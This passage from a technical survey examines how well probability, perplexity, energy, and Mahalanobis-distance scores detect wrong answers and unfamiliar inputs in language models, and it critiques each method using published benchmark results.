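On real answers, the correction for length goes too far. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, had a base version of Llama 3.1 translate sentences, summarise news articles and solve school arithmetic problems, then fitted a straight line to each score as a function of answer length. Uncertainty measured by sequence probability rose with length, as expected, but uncertainty measured by perplexity fell. Differences in quality can't explain either trend in translation, because translation quality hardly changed with length.

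*REFA* (2024), a paper on preference tuning, suggests an explanation for the fall. It conjectures that once a model has begun a sentence or a line of thought, later tokens become easier to predict, so easy tokens make up more of the average over a long answer. The paper reports that its own models behaved this way.

Vashurin, Goloburda and their colleagues propose subtracting from each score the part that the fitted line predicts from length. This improved the scores on their tasks. But longer arithmetic solutions were wrong more often, so part of the trend with length was legitimate, and restoring that part requires examples of known quality. The correction would be harder still to apply to an assistant, which writes one-word replies to some kinds of request and long essays for others, because a line fitted to the mixture would partly describe which requests get long answers.

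Both the sum and the average can also hide a single very uncertain token in an otherwise confident answer, as *Language Model Cascades* (2024) points out. In a 50-token biography where 49 tokens have probability 0.99 and the year of birth has probability 0.2, the sequence probability is 0.12 and the perplexity is 1.04. If all 50 tokens had probability 0.95, the figures would be 0.08 and 1.05. Both scores therefore rate the biography with the doubtful year as safer, even though that year is the token most likely to be wrong.

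### One answer in many wordings

One can try to correct for length. A more basic difficulty is that a classifier's labels are mutually exclusive, but different strings of text can give the same answer. "Lost card" and "balance" are competing labels, while "At 9" and "It opens at 9" give the same answer, so the probability of that answer is split between them.

For example, someone might ask a bank's assistant when two of its branches open, and the model might spread its probability like this:

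| First branch | Probability | Second branch | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At 9" | 0.40 | "At 9" | 0.40 |
| "It opens at 9" | 0.30 | "At 10" | 0.35 |
| "9 a.m." | 0.25 | "At 8" | 0.25 |
| "At 10" | 0.05 | | |

The model is 95% sure that the first branch opens at nine and only 40% sure about the second. The top sequence probability is 0.40 in both cases. Perplexity can't tell the cases apart either, since the string "At 9" has the same number of tokens and the same probability each time. (Semantic entropy, a later subject, adds up the wordings before it compares answers.)

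The number of acceptable wordings also varies widely between requests. There are few ways to give a phone number and countless ways to write a polite letter of complaint. The letter will have a tiny sequence probability however often the model has seen such letters, and its perplexity will probably be higher too, because many words could come next at each step. The score therefore doesn't keep its meaning in free text. Low confidence, which in a classifier meant that the model couldn't decide between labels, may only mean in an assistant that the request allows many wordings.

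### Dividing by the base model

A language model can also compute the probability of the *input* rather than the answer, but the raw probability is a poor measure of novelty because it tends to fall as texts get longer. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used newsgroup posts as the reference set and short film-review sentences as unfamiliar inputs. The probability of the text under a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had an AUROC of 0.8%, far worse than chance. The newsgroup posts were much longer and so had lower probabilities, which meant they were almost always ranked as less familiar than the reviews. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 99.2%, but it would be detecting short texts rather than unfamiliar ones.

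Their remedy uses two models, a base model and a copy fine-tuned on the reference set. The score is the ratio of the probabilities the two assign to the same text:

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(x)}, \qquad \log S(x) = \sum_t \Big[ \log p_{\text{base}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{tuned}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \Big]$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $x_t$. Higher means more unfamiliar.

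The second form shows why general fluency cancels. Suppose we fine-tune the copy on bank messages, and a customer's rare surname has probability 0.00001 under both models. The surname makes the raw probability of the message 100,000 times smaller but leaves the ratio unchanged. If the word "overdraft" has probability 0.001 under the base model and 0.01 under the tuned one, it divides the ratio by ten. Whatever makes a text hard for both models cancels, including most of the effect of its length, leaving the difference made by fine-tuning.

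Zhang and colleagues also partly answer the objection that a model of familiar text supplies only one of the two likelihoods needed to estimate the odds that an input is unfamiliar. They use the base model to estimate the other, assuming that unfamiliar inputs will be ordinary human language of some other kind.

With newsgroup posts as the reference, the ratio's AUROC was 100.0% on the film-review sentences and on every other far-shift dataset tested with the same model. On CLINC150's out-of-scope requests, a near shift, it was 91.7%, against 82.1% for the raw probability. The Mahalanobis distance of Podolskiy and colleagues scored 98.2% when rerun on the same split, but it used the 150 intent labels, while the ratio used none. On SNIPS, which has only a few intents, the ratio scored 99.3% and the distance 97.8%.

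The assumption about ordinary language can make detection worse. Spam text messages often contain deliberate misspellings, to which the base model also assigns low probability, so dividing by its probability removes the signal that distinguishes spam. On a collection of text messages, the raw probability scored 96.0% and the ratio 86.6%. Fine-tuning the numerator on examples of spam raised the ratio's score to 100.0%, but then the unfamiliar inputs were no longer unknown. On Enron's emails, the ratio did better, scoring 99.1% against 72.1% for the raw probability. An operator choosing between the two scores would therefore need some idea of what kind of unusual input to expect.

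The experiments closest to an assistant used three Llama 2 models specialised in mathematics, law and medicine, and asked them questions from outside their fields. Because short questions carry little evidence, Zhang and colleagues also had each model answer and computed the ratio on the answer as well. Their reasoning was that a specialised model answers strangely outside its field. For example, when asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, the mathematics model calculated a percentage of the fifty states and answered 30.

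| Model's field | Question only | Answer only | Question and answer together | Answer, given the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 13.0 | 61.4 | 63.6 | 75.1 |
| Law | 38.7 | 88.8 | 26.9 | 13.1 |
| Medicine | 92.7 | 80.1 | 90.7 | 35.2 |

*AUROC in percent for telling questions in the model's field from general yes-or-no questions, from Zhang and colleagues.*

The best version differs in each row, and the best one for mathematics is the worst for law and medicine. Zhang and colleagues recommend the answer-only ratio. Their full results support that for law, but in all twelve mathematics comparisons the answer-only ratio did worse than the ratio for the answer given the question, and in one it fell to 49.6%. Someone with no examples of unfamiliar questions could not tell which of the four to use, and the wrong one can produce a detector that tends to rate unfamiliar questions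 as more familiar than familiar ones.

To compute the ratio, the operator needs a model fine-tuned on the reference set, the base model it came from, and the probability of every token under both. This is easy with open weights, but customers of a closed assistant would have to run an open pair of models alongside it.

The meaning of the ratio is also unclear for a general assistant and its base model. Instruction tuning on a broad mixture makes the reference set very broad. Preference tuning trains the model to write what people like, so the tuned probabilities no longer estimate how common a text is in any collection. The tests on specialist models give little guidance for this case.

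### Catching wrong answers

Sequence probability and perplexity have a better record at error detection, at least on short answers. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) compared 28 scores on four question-answering datasets, using base versions of Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. It judged each score by discarding the least confident answers and measuring how much the average quality of the rest improved. The result, called the prediction-rejection ratio, is 1 if the score orders the answers as well as possible and 0 if it does no better than chance.

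Averaged over the four datasets, sequence probability tied for first on both models, with ratios of 0.48 on Mistral and 0.43 on Stable LM. Perplexity was slightly behind, at 0.43 and 0.41. Sequence probability's result is impressive for a score that requires no extra computation, and the benchmark paper criticizes many studies for leaving it out of their comparisons.

The averages hide differences between models and tasks. On multiple-choice exam questions, sequence probability was the best of all 28 scores for Stable LM. On arithmetic, it did much better than perplexity with Mistral (0.47 against 0.31) but worse with Stable LM (0.35 against 0.43), so neither score is a safe default for worked solutions.

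Answer length made a bigger difference. The next table pools the question-answering results with those for translation and summarisation, where perplexity gave mixed results. The last row shows a score that samples several answers and measures how closely they agree in meaning.

| Score | 1–2 characters | 7–24 | 86–138 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
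| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

*Prediction-rejection ratio by length of answer, from the LM-Polygraph benchmark.*

When answers are only a character or two long, mostly multiple-choice letters, the model is practically a classifier, and the scores that need little compute perform best. When answers are a few sentences long, these scores lose most of their value, while agreement remains mostly as useful as before. The columns differ in task as well as answer length, so length alone may not explain the whole decline. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if compounding token probabilities and alternative wordings cause the problem.

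*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar overall ranking on newer models. It compared 21 methods on Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3, using trivia, arithmetic and programming tasks, and two agreement scores performed best overall. How well each method worked depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering.

### Instruction-tuned models

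Except in one fact-checking test, the LM-Polygraph results for sequence probability come from base models. In that test, instruction-tuned models wrote biographies of 100 people. The text was split into separate claims, and GPT-4 judged whether each was true. The probability of a claim's tokens separated false claims from true ones with an AUROC of 65% for Mistral in English, 59% for a Russian model and 51% for a Chinese one. Perplexity scored 62%, 48% and 50%.

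Claim-conditioned probability, a score designed to handle alternative wordings, did better, with 74%, 67% and 61%. A second model sorts the other tokens the model might have written by meaning. Alternatives that preserve the claim raise the score, those that contradict it lower the score, and the rest are ignored. If a model writes that a town is "large" with probability 0.40, and the alternatives are "big" at 0.35 and "small" at 0.25, the ordinary token probability is 0.40 and the claim-conditioned probability is 0.75. The improvement suggests that wording causes part of the weakness of plain token probabilities, though 61% is still a poor result.

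In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) tested whether instruction-tuned models give good confidence scores when the answer is again one of a fixed set of labels. They used nine models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered four-option questions from five datasets, and the confidence score was the highest softmax probability among the letters A to D. The score doesn't depend on the answer's length or wording, so these are about the easiest conditions for using softmax confidence with an assistant.

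Their measure is the area under the risk–coverage curve. They sort the answers by confidence, find the error rate among the top one, two, three and so on, and average these rates. If a model gets three of four questions right, the average is 6% when the wrong answer is the least confident and 52% when it is the most confident. Lower is better, and the figure depends on both the model's accuracy and how well its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

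The softmax score's performance ranged from excellent to very bad. For Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, the area was 1.9% on a reading-comprehension dataset and 25.6% on questions about summaries of documents. For Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, the area was 50.5% on general exam questions.

Eusebi and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict errors, to find out how much of this was avoidable. The probe used the softmax score and measurements of how the internal vector builds up from layer to layer, such as whether a layer's contribution points towards the final result or against it. It beat the softmax score in 41 of 45 combinations of model and dataset, and reduced the areas above to 1.1%, 8.8% and 28.7%. The models' answers were the same under both scores, so all of the improvement came from ranking them better.

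The comparison somewhat favors the probe, which was trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong, separately for each model and dataset, while the softmax score needs no marked answers. When the experimenters held out one dataset and trained on the others, the probe beat softmax only some of the time. A bank that wanted such a probe would first have to mark its own assistant's answers, and the method currently works only where the answer is a single choice.

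Even so, the models' internal vectors held usable evidence about their errors that the option probabilities lacked. Similarly, in the untuned LLaMA results, the distance score separated texts that the label probabilities could not. Eusebi and colleagues did not run the same questions on the base versions of the nine models, so their results don't show whether instruction tuning took the evidence out of the probabilities.

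## Energy scores over a vocabulary

The energy score keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax removes. If that level helps identify unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers, the energy score could provide some information that the probabilities lack. The main reason to expect this is that in classifiers, the energy score supposedly tracks how common an input is.

### The density argument

*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) treats a classifier's logits as defining a joint probability of inputs and labels:

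$$p(x, y) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}$$

$Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities of all possible pairs add up to 1. Summing over the labels gives a density for the input alone:

$$p(x) = \frac{\sum_y e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}, \qquad \log p(x) = S(x) - \log Z$$

As *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) notes, $Z$ does not depend on the input, so ranking inputs by energy score is the same as ranking them by this density.

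The algebra is correct, but it shows only that the energy score matches a density that the energy score itself defines. Almost any positive function of the input becomes a density once one divides it by its total. The argument also needs this density to resemble the one that real inputs come from, and for that Liu and colleagues, who proposed the score, rely on training. The loss for an input with correct label $y$ is

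$$\mathcal{L} = -f_y(x) + S(x)$$

and each training step raises the correct logit and lowers the others. For the logits (2, 1, 0), with the first label correct, a gradient step of size 1 on the logits gives (2.33, 0.76, −0.09), and the energy score rises from 2.41 to 2.59. They conclude that training raises the score on familiar inputs in general.

But $S(x)$ enters the loss with a plus sign, so the loss rewards a correct logit that is high relative to the energy score, not a high energy score itself. One of their own comparisons also counts against the density explanation. It includes a network trained, as *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* proposes, to fit the density of its images as well as their labels. With CIFAR-10 as the reference set and house numbers as the unfamiliar images, that network's density had an AUROC of 67%, against 91% for the energy score of an ordinary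 classifier. The energy score's success on images therefore probably has some cause other than density.

### An unconstrained constant

The argument has another gap, because training does not fix the overall level of the logits. Adding 5 to every logit, which changes (6, 1, 0) to (11, 6, 5), raises the energy score from 6.01 to 11.01 without changing the loss. *ZeroPoint* (2026), a paper on energy-based decision models, explains that the amount added can be any function $c(x)$ of the input, and that the energy score rises by exactly $c(x)$.

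If $c(x)$ is the same for every input, only the threshold moves, but if it varies between inputs, it can completely change their ranking. For example, subtracting $2S(x)$ from every logit turns the energy score into $-S(x)$. The classifier would make the same predictions with the same confidence, but its average AUROC in the CIFAR-10 tests would drop from 91.9% to 8.1%. The weakness therefore affects classifiers as much as language models, and measuring accuracy or calibration would not reveal it.

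*TriScore* (2026) addresses a related problem, that some labels generally have higher logits than others on familiar inputs. It subtracts each label's average logit before computing the energy. This removes those differences between labels but leaves $c(x)$ unchanged, because it subtracts the same numbers from every input's logits.

In practice, networks are unlikely to learn such a $c(x)$. Under plain gradient descent, the updates to the final layer cancel across labels, because they subtract from the other labels' weights, in total, as much as they add to the correct label's. The average logit then depends on the average of the starting weights, which is close to zero, and weight decay (a common penalty on large weights) shrinks it further. When the average logit is near zero, a high energy score means that the logits are far apart, as training makes them on familiar inputs. Language models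 are mostly trained with other optimisers, whose updates don't cancel exactly.

The blog post *What does a language model model?* offers a similar intuition for language models. In contexts like those in the training text, training pushes the logit of the observed next token far up and the rest far down, so the sum of exponentials is large. In bizarre contexts, training hasn't pushed the logits in any particular direction, and they probably stay small. The post presents this as a suspicion and leaves open whether anyone can formalize it mathematically. It also notes that logits may be small in reasonable contexts that the model has learned badly.

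Developers can set the level deliberately. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier with a penalty for low energy scores on familiar images and high scores on a large set of unrelated images, and the average FPR95 fell from 33.0% to 3.3%. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) trains text and image generators to use the spare constant as an energy, aiming to make their output more coherent. Both methods require further training, so they don't help an operator who uses an assistant without modifying it.

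### From labels to tokens

For a language model, the input at step $t$ is the prompt $x$ together with the answer so far, and the sum runs over the vocabulary $V$:

$$S_t = \log \sum_{v \in V} e^{f_v(x,\, y_{<t})}$$

If the density argument applied here, $S_t$ would measure how common the text so far is. The level of the logits would then have to track how familiar the context is, but the training loss depends only on the probability of the next token.

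A high score over a vocabulary is also weaker evidence that a message resembles the reference set. A classifier's labels come from that set, so a high logit for "lost card" is some evidence that a message resembles the set's lost-card messages. A language model's vocabulary does not depend on the reference set, and a fluent message about visas for Peru has likely next words even if the set contains nothing about visas.

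A large vocabulary also makes the energy score ambiguous. If 100,000 tokens all have a logit of 0, the model is completely uncertain and the score is log 100,000 = 11.5. The score is also 11.5 if one token has a logit of 11.5 and the others contribute almost nothing, but then the model is almost certain. With only three labels, a complete tie at 0 gives a score of log 3 = 1.1.

To score a whole answer, one averages $S_t$ over its tokens. This average is meaningful only if the levels at different steps are comparable, but the constant can differ at every step. Averaging can also hide a signal that is present in only some of the tokens. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) computed energy for a language-model agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban and writes out some reasoning before it acts. Average energy over the action tokens correlated at 0.54 with how much the rewards varied between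 attempts. For average energy over the reasoning or the full response, the correlation was indistinguishable from noise.

### Plain energy as a baseline

The LLaMA experiments with newsgroup posts and banking requests tested whether energy detects unfamiliar inputs, but they computed it from label tokens, which brought back a classifier's fixed list of labels. The free-text tests described below all measure error detection, so they give almost no evidence about whether energy detects unfamiliar requests.

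Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used plain averaged energy as one of the baselines in *D2HScore*. Their own method measures how internal vectors spread out and change between layers. They used five open-weight models, all tuned to follow instructions or to reason. The table compares energy with the average top next-token probability on three of them.

| Model | School arithmetic | Science theorems | Exam questions | Reading comprehension |
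|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 57.7 / 58.0 | 52.5 / 51.4 | 52.3 / 46.7 | 39.5 / 43.9 |
| Qwen1.5, 7 billion | 73.7 / 69.0 | 67.3 / 68.1 | 56.4 / 53.5 | 46.8 / 45.0 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama, 8 billion | 64.4 / 64.1 | 49.4 / 54.4 | 91.7 / 88.4 | 94.3 / 92.5 |

*AUROC in percent for telling right answers from wrong ones, energy first and top next-token probability second, from Ding and colleagues.*

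Energy beat the top probability in 11 of 20 comparisons across all the models and datasets tested. The two scores mostly rise and fall together, so the choice of model and task matters much more than the choice of score. On reading comprehension, energy was an excellent detector for one model and worse than random for another.

The very high figures for the distilled Llama may partly reflect the set-up. Ding and colleagues cut every response off at 1,024 tokens, and a reasoning model that has not finished by then gets no credit. A score that only detected long, unfinished reasoning would therefore do well.

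### Semantic Energy

Semantic entropy fails when a model repeats one wrong answer. All the samples agree in meaning, so the entropy is zero and the answer looks certain. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan et al., 2025) found that when all of Qwen3-8B's answers to a Chinese trivia question agreed, they were wrong 44% of the time. Such agreement is especially common in assistants, because preference tuning tends to make their samples more alike.

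Their method uses logits to tell such cases apart:

1. Sample $n$ answers to the question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. For each answer, average the logits of the tokens that the model chose and flip the sign. This is the energy of the answer.
4. Add up the energies of the answers in a group $C$ and divide by $n$.

$$U(C) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \in C} \frac{1}{L_i} \sum_{t=1}^{L_i} f_{y_t^{(i)}}$$

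Here $L_i$ is the length of answer $i$, and $f_{y_t^{(i)}}$ is the logit of its $t$-th token. Lower energy means a more reliable answer. Suppose a bank's assistant answers a question about opening hours five times. Four answers mean "at 9" and have average logits of 20, 22, 21 and 21, and the fifth means "at 10" and has an average logit of 18. The first group's energy is −84/5 = −16.8 and the second's is −18/5 = −3.6, so "at 9" is the more reliable answer. If all five answers agreed, semantic entropy would be zero regardless of the logits, but the energy would be −21 with average logits of 21 and −15 with average logits of 15.

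This score is closely related to the energy score summed over the vocabulary but, despite its name, is not the same. A token's logit equals its log-probability plus $S_t$, so the average logit of an answer is its average log-probability, which perplexity already measures, plus its plain averaged energy. Any gain from using logits instead of probabilities comes from $S_t$, which training leaves unconstrained.

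Ma and colleagues tested Semantic Energy on Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B, using trivia questions in Chinese and English. Its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was higher than that of semantic entropy in all four tests. For Qwen3 on English questions, it was 74.8%, compared with 69.6%. On questions where all samples agreed, semantic entropy is always zero, so its AUROC was exactly 50%. Semantic Energy scored between 58.9% and 66.7% on these questions, and Ma and colleagues report an average gain of more than 13 points.

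An AUROC in the sixties is weak, though useful when there is no alternative. The only baseline was semantic entropy, which was bound to score 50% on those questions. Perplexity, which needs no logits, might have done just as well on them, so the gain does not show that energy adds anything to ordinary token probabilities.

Ma and colleagues themselves warn that the method is not "a flawless, ultimate solution". They write that the training loss does not depend on the scale of the logits, so logits behave like energies only because of implicit constraints from initialisation and regularisation. The warning is right, but "scale" is the wrong word, because doubling the logits (6, 1, 0) raises the top probability from 0.991 to 0.99995, which changes the loss. The loss stays the same only when the same constant is added to every logit.

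Their formula gives different results even if the same constant is added to the logits of every token for every question. Subtracting 30 from all the logits in the opening-hours example leaves every probability unchanged, but the group energies become 7.2 for "at 9" and 2.4 for "at 10", which makes the single "at 10" answer look more reliable than the four "at 9" answers.

### Spilled Energy

Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, compare energies at two consecutive steps. The chain rule writes the probability of a text as a product of ratios:

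$$p(a, b, c) = p(a) \cdot \frac{p(a, b)}{p(a)} \cdot \frac{p(a, b, c)}{p(a, b)}$$

The term $p(a, b)$ appears once on top and once, a step later, underneath. In the model, the top of the softmax fraction for token $b$ is the exponential of $b$'s logit, and the bottom of the next fraction is the sum of exponentials over everything that could follow $b$. Minut and colleagues reason that both quantities stand for $p(a, b)$ and should therefore match. They call the difference between them spilled energy and take a large difference as a sign of error:

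$$\Delta = f_b(a) - \log \sum_{v \in V} e^{f_v(a,\, b)}$$

If the model continues "The capital of Italy is" with "Sydney" at a logit of 12, and the energy score after "Sydney" is 7, the spilled energy is the difference, 5. If "Rome" has a logit of 18 and the energy score after it is 17.5, the spilled energy is 0.5. The energy score after the answer is also tested on its own, with the sign flipped, under the name marginalized energy. This is the plain energy measured at the answer instead of averaged over the whole text.

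*What does a language model model?* points out that the two quantities need not match. Training teaches the model how likely each next token is *given* the text before it, and a logit can represent this without representing the probability of the whole text. One can also add the same constant to every logit at a step, choosing it so that the energy score equals the logit of the token just written. The shifted model assigns the same probability as before to every text, true or false, but its spilled energy is zero everywhere. A non-zero value therefore doesn't show that the model's probabilities are inconsistent. If spilled energy helps to find errors, the likely reason is an empirical tendency for logits to be smaller after an odd continuation.

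(The published definition gives the difference in two forms with opposite signs. The formula above follows the form that the blog post uses. With the other sign, a low probability for the chosen token itself would raise the score, and part of its success would come from ordinary token probability.)

Spilled energy helps in many cases. In a first test, Minut and colleagues gave models sums of 13-digit numbers with right and wrong answers, and made the wrong ones by adding a random amount to the right answer. Spilled energy separated right answers from wrong ones better than the logit did, even when the wrong answers were off by 10 or less. But these errors were planted, and a number the model would not have written may be easier to detect than the model's own mistake.

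The main test used the models' own answers on nine benchmarks covering trivia, mathematics, film facts, sentiment, inference between sentences, and pronoun reference. It can be used to compare base and instruction-tuned versions.

| Model | Logit | Marginalized energy, minimum | Marginalized energy, maximum | Spilled energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, base | 56.9 | 57.7 | 59.4 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3, instruction-tuned | 54.6 | 62.9 | 65.7 | 73.2 |
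| Mistral, base | 49.5 | 77.2 | 74.6 | 73.9 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 63.4 | 71.1 | 53.7 | 77.5 |

*AUROC in percent for detecting wrong answers, averaged over nine benchmarks, from Minut and colleagues. "Minimum" and "maximum" are two ways of combining the tokens of an answer.*

Spilled energy did about four points better on the tuned version of both models. Minut and colleagues report that the plain logit got worse on Llama, and suggest that tuning made the model overconfident. But on Mistral the logit improved by 14 points, while marginalized energy fell by 6 to 21. Conflicting results from two pairs of models are not enough to support a general claim about how instruction tuning affects energy. The tuned and base versions also gave different answers, so the scores were tested on different errors.

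Spilled energy's advantage over the logit is less secure than it looks in the table, which uses the maximum over answer tokens for the logit and the minimum for spilled energy. In the paper's appendix, the base Llama's logit scores 72.6% with the minimum, higher than spilled energy's 68.7%.

Averages over nine benchmarks hide very uneven results. For the tuned Mistral, spilled energy scored 91.8% on trivia and 49.0% on one of the pronoun tests, which is no better than guessing. For the base Llama, it scored 99.97% on inference between sentences. That is suspiciously high for a task where mistakes should be subtle, and the wrong answers may have shared some obvious form.

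Whether the minimum or maximum version of marginalized energy works better depends on the task, so an operator with no marked answers would not know which to use. On the sentiment benchmark, the tuned Llama scored 14.4% with the minimum and 85.6% with the maximum. On trivia questions that came with a supporting passage, it scored 97.6% with the minimum and 30.7% with the maximum. For each model, the two sentiment scores add up to exactly 100%. This would happen if the answer were a single token, so that both versions used the same number, and the two versions counted opposite ends of the scale as the warning.

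Spilled energy also depends on finding the tokens that contain the answer. For benchmarks with a fixed set of answers, Minut and colleagues searched the text for the label. For the others, they used a second language model to extract the short answer, which worked for 87–94% of responses, and dropped the rest. Restricting the score to these tokens improved it by about 24%, because it otherwise produces false alarms at commas, full stops and the first words of sentences, where many continuations are plausible whether or not the text is correct. The method has no obvious way to score a letter of complaint, which contains no short answer like "Rome" in a sentence about the capital of Italy.

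## Distance scores without classes

The Mahalanobis distance is computed from a model's internal vectors, not from its output layer as softmax confidence and energy are. An assistant has internal vectors just as RoBERTa does, but without labels there are no class means to measure the distance from.

### One Gaussian for everything

With labels, the covariance describes only how much the vectors spread within a class. With a single mean for everything, it must also cover the differences between the kinds of text in the reference set:

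$$\Sigma_{\text{all}} = \Sigma_{\text{within}} + \Sigma_{\text{between}}$$

The second term is the spread of the class means around the overall mean, and it shrinks distances in the directions that separate the classes. Suppose a bank's messages differ along one dimension, with lost-card messages centred on −5 and balance requests on +5, both with variance 1 and equally common. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 1 + 25 = 26. A message at 0 resembles neither kind. Its squared distance to the nearest class mean is 25, which would flag it as unusual, but its squared distance from the single Gaussian is 0. A typical lost-card message, at −5, scores 25/26 ≈ 0.96, so the single Gaussian wrongly ranks it as more unusual than the message at 0.

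A single Gaussian suits a reference set that forms one cluster. Pretrained models tend to give each domain its own cluster, as Uppaal and colleagues argued, so the label-free distance should do well on far shifts and worse on near ones.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, adapted the distance to models that write text. Their models have an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. They average the encoder's final-layer vectors over the $L$ input tokens and the decoder's over the $T$ output tokens:

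$$z = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} h_i, \qquad w = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t$$

They then fit one Gaussian to the input vectors of the training data and another to the vectors of its human-written outputs. This gives an input distance, which can be computed before the model writes anything, and an output distance, which can be computed only after it has answered.

### Subtracting a background

A text can be far from the reference mean for reasons unrelated to its domain. A very long news article full of rare names is unusual among BBC articles, but it would be unusual in almost any collection. The relative Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by subtracting the distance to a second Gaussian, fitted on a broad background set:

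$$\text{RMD}(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) \; - \; (z-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

A higher relative distance means a more unfamiliar text. For example, suppose the first dimension of a representation reflects length and the second reflects topic. The reference set has mean 0 and variance 1 in both. The background set has the same mean and the same variance in length, but a variance of 9 in topic because it covers many more topics. An unusually long text at (3, 0) and a text on a strange topic at (0, 3) both have a squared distance of 9 from the reference set. Subtracting their squared background distances, 9 and 1, gives relative distances of 0 and 8, so only the text on the strange topic still stands out.

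The relative distance ranks inputs by the ratio of two Gaussian densities, because the negative log-density of a Gaussian is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant. Zhang and colleagues' probability score is also a ratio, dividing a base model's probability by a fine-tuned model's. Both methods assume that unfamiliar inputs will resemble the background, so an input unlike either the reference set or the background can be mistaken for a familiar one. For example, if both sets are centered at 0 in some direction, where the reference set has variance 4 and the background has variance 1, an input at 6 gets a score of 9 − 36 = −27, which marks it as extremely familiar.

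An earlier version for classifiers used data from all the classes together as the background. Ren and colleagues had no classes, so they used outside data from C4, a large collection of English web pages, and ParaCrawl, a collection of translated sentences from the web. For the output background, they ran their own model on these inputs and fitted the Gaussian to its outputs, so they didn't need human-written summaries of web pages. They also expected the model's poor outputs on strange inputs to sharpen the contrast with good human-written ones.

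### Summaries

The first test used the summarisation network PEGASUS, fine-tuned on XSum, a set of BBC news articles with very short summaries. Ren and colleagues fitted the reference and background Gaussians on 10,000 examples each. Articles from CNN, the *Daily Mail* and the other publishers in the Newsroom set served as near shifts. Reddit stories, forum threads and chat dialogues served as far shifts.

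| Score | CNN and *Daily Mail* (near) | Newsroom (near) | Reddit stories (far) | Chat dialogues (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 42.4 | 66.5 | 90.9 | 85.1 |
| Energy, averaged over the summary | 46.0 | 59.2 | 96.0 | 98.1 |
| Mahalanobis, article | 65.1 | 79.9 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, article | 82.8 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Mahalanobis, summary | 94.4 | 93.3 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
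| Relative Mahalanobis, summary | 95.8 | 96.2 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

*AUROC in percent, with BBC articles as the reference set, from Ren and colleagues.*

Perplexity made the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles look slightly more familiar than the BBC ones, while the relative distance of the summaries separated the two groups almost perfectly. For some of the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, the model produced only the sentence "All images are copyrighted." A stock sentence like this can easily have a high probability, which may help explain why perplexity was misleading. But it looks nothing like a human summary, so the output distance is large. Ren and colleagues give a similar reason why output distances work better than input distances on this task.

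The energy row tests energy as a novelty detector, whereas the free-text tests in the previous section measured only errors. Averaged energy was very good on far shifts and close to chance on near ones. Averaging perplexity over ten runs with randomly disabled neurons improved the near-shift results to 49.7% and 77.4%, but it takes ten times the computation and still performed far worse than the distance scores.

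Subtracting the background helped most with the input distance on near shifts, where it added 13 to 18 points. Ren and colleagues did better still with a simpler score, the output of a logistic regression trained to tell the vectors of BBC articles from those of web pages. It reached 99.7% on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. If both Gaussians had the same covariance, the squared terms in the relative distance would cancel and leave a linear classifier of this kind. However, the relative distance is a better measure of how unfamiliar a text is. It placed the other news sources between the BBC and the far shifts, while the regression's scores for near and far shifts largely overlapped.

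### The legal sentences

The second model translated English into French. Ren and colleagues trained it on WMT15, a public collection of sentence pairs, and tested it on text from other sources. The table also includes word overlap and translation quality to help interpret the model's AUROCs. Word overlap is the percentage of distinct words in the test sentences that also occur in the training data, and quality is an automatic rating of the translations from 0 to 1.

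| Test sentences | Relative Mahalanobis, input | Perplexity | Word overlap | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out WMT15 (familiar) | | | 45.4 | 0.67 |
| News from 2014 | 79.8 | 57.0 | 39.0 | 0.73 |
| Law | 38.9 | 39.2 | 48.8 | 0.78 |
| Medicine | 84.0 | 36.3 | 33.5 | 0.64 |
| Subtitles | 96.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 0.55 |
| Koran | 95.7 | 65.7 | 32.6 | 0.49 |

*The first two columns give AUROC in percent against held-out WMT15 sentences, from Ren and colleagues.*

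No tested score reached an AUROC above 51.1% on legal text. The relative distance ranked legal sentences as *more* familiar than held-out sentences from the training collection, and using a different background set lowered its AUROC further, to 26.9%. But the legal sentences shared more vocabulary with the training data than the held-out sentences did, and the model translated them best of all. They counted as out-of-distribution only because they came from a different collection. An operator who wants good translations would not want an alarm on them, so the low AUROC reflects the benchmark's labels more than a flaw in the distance.

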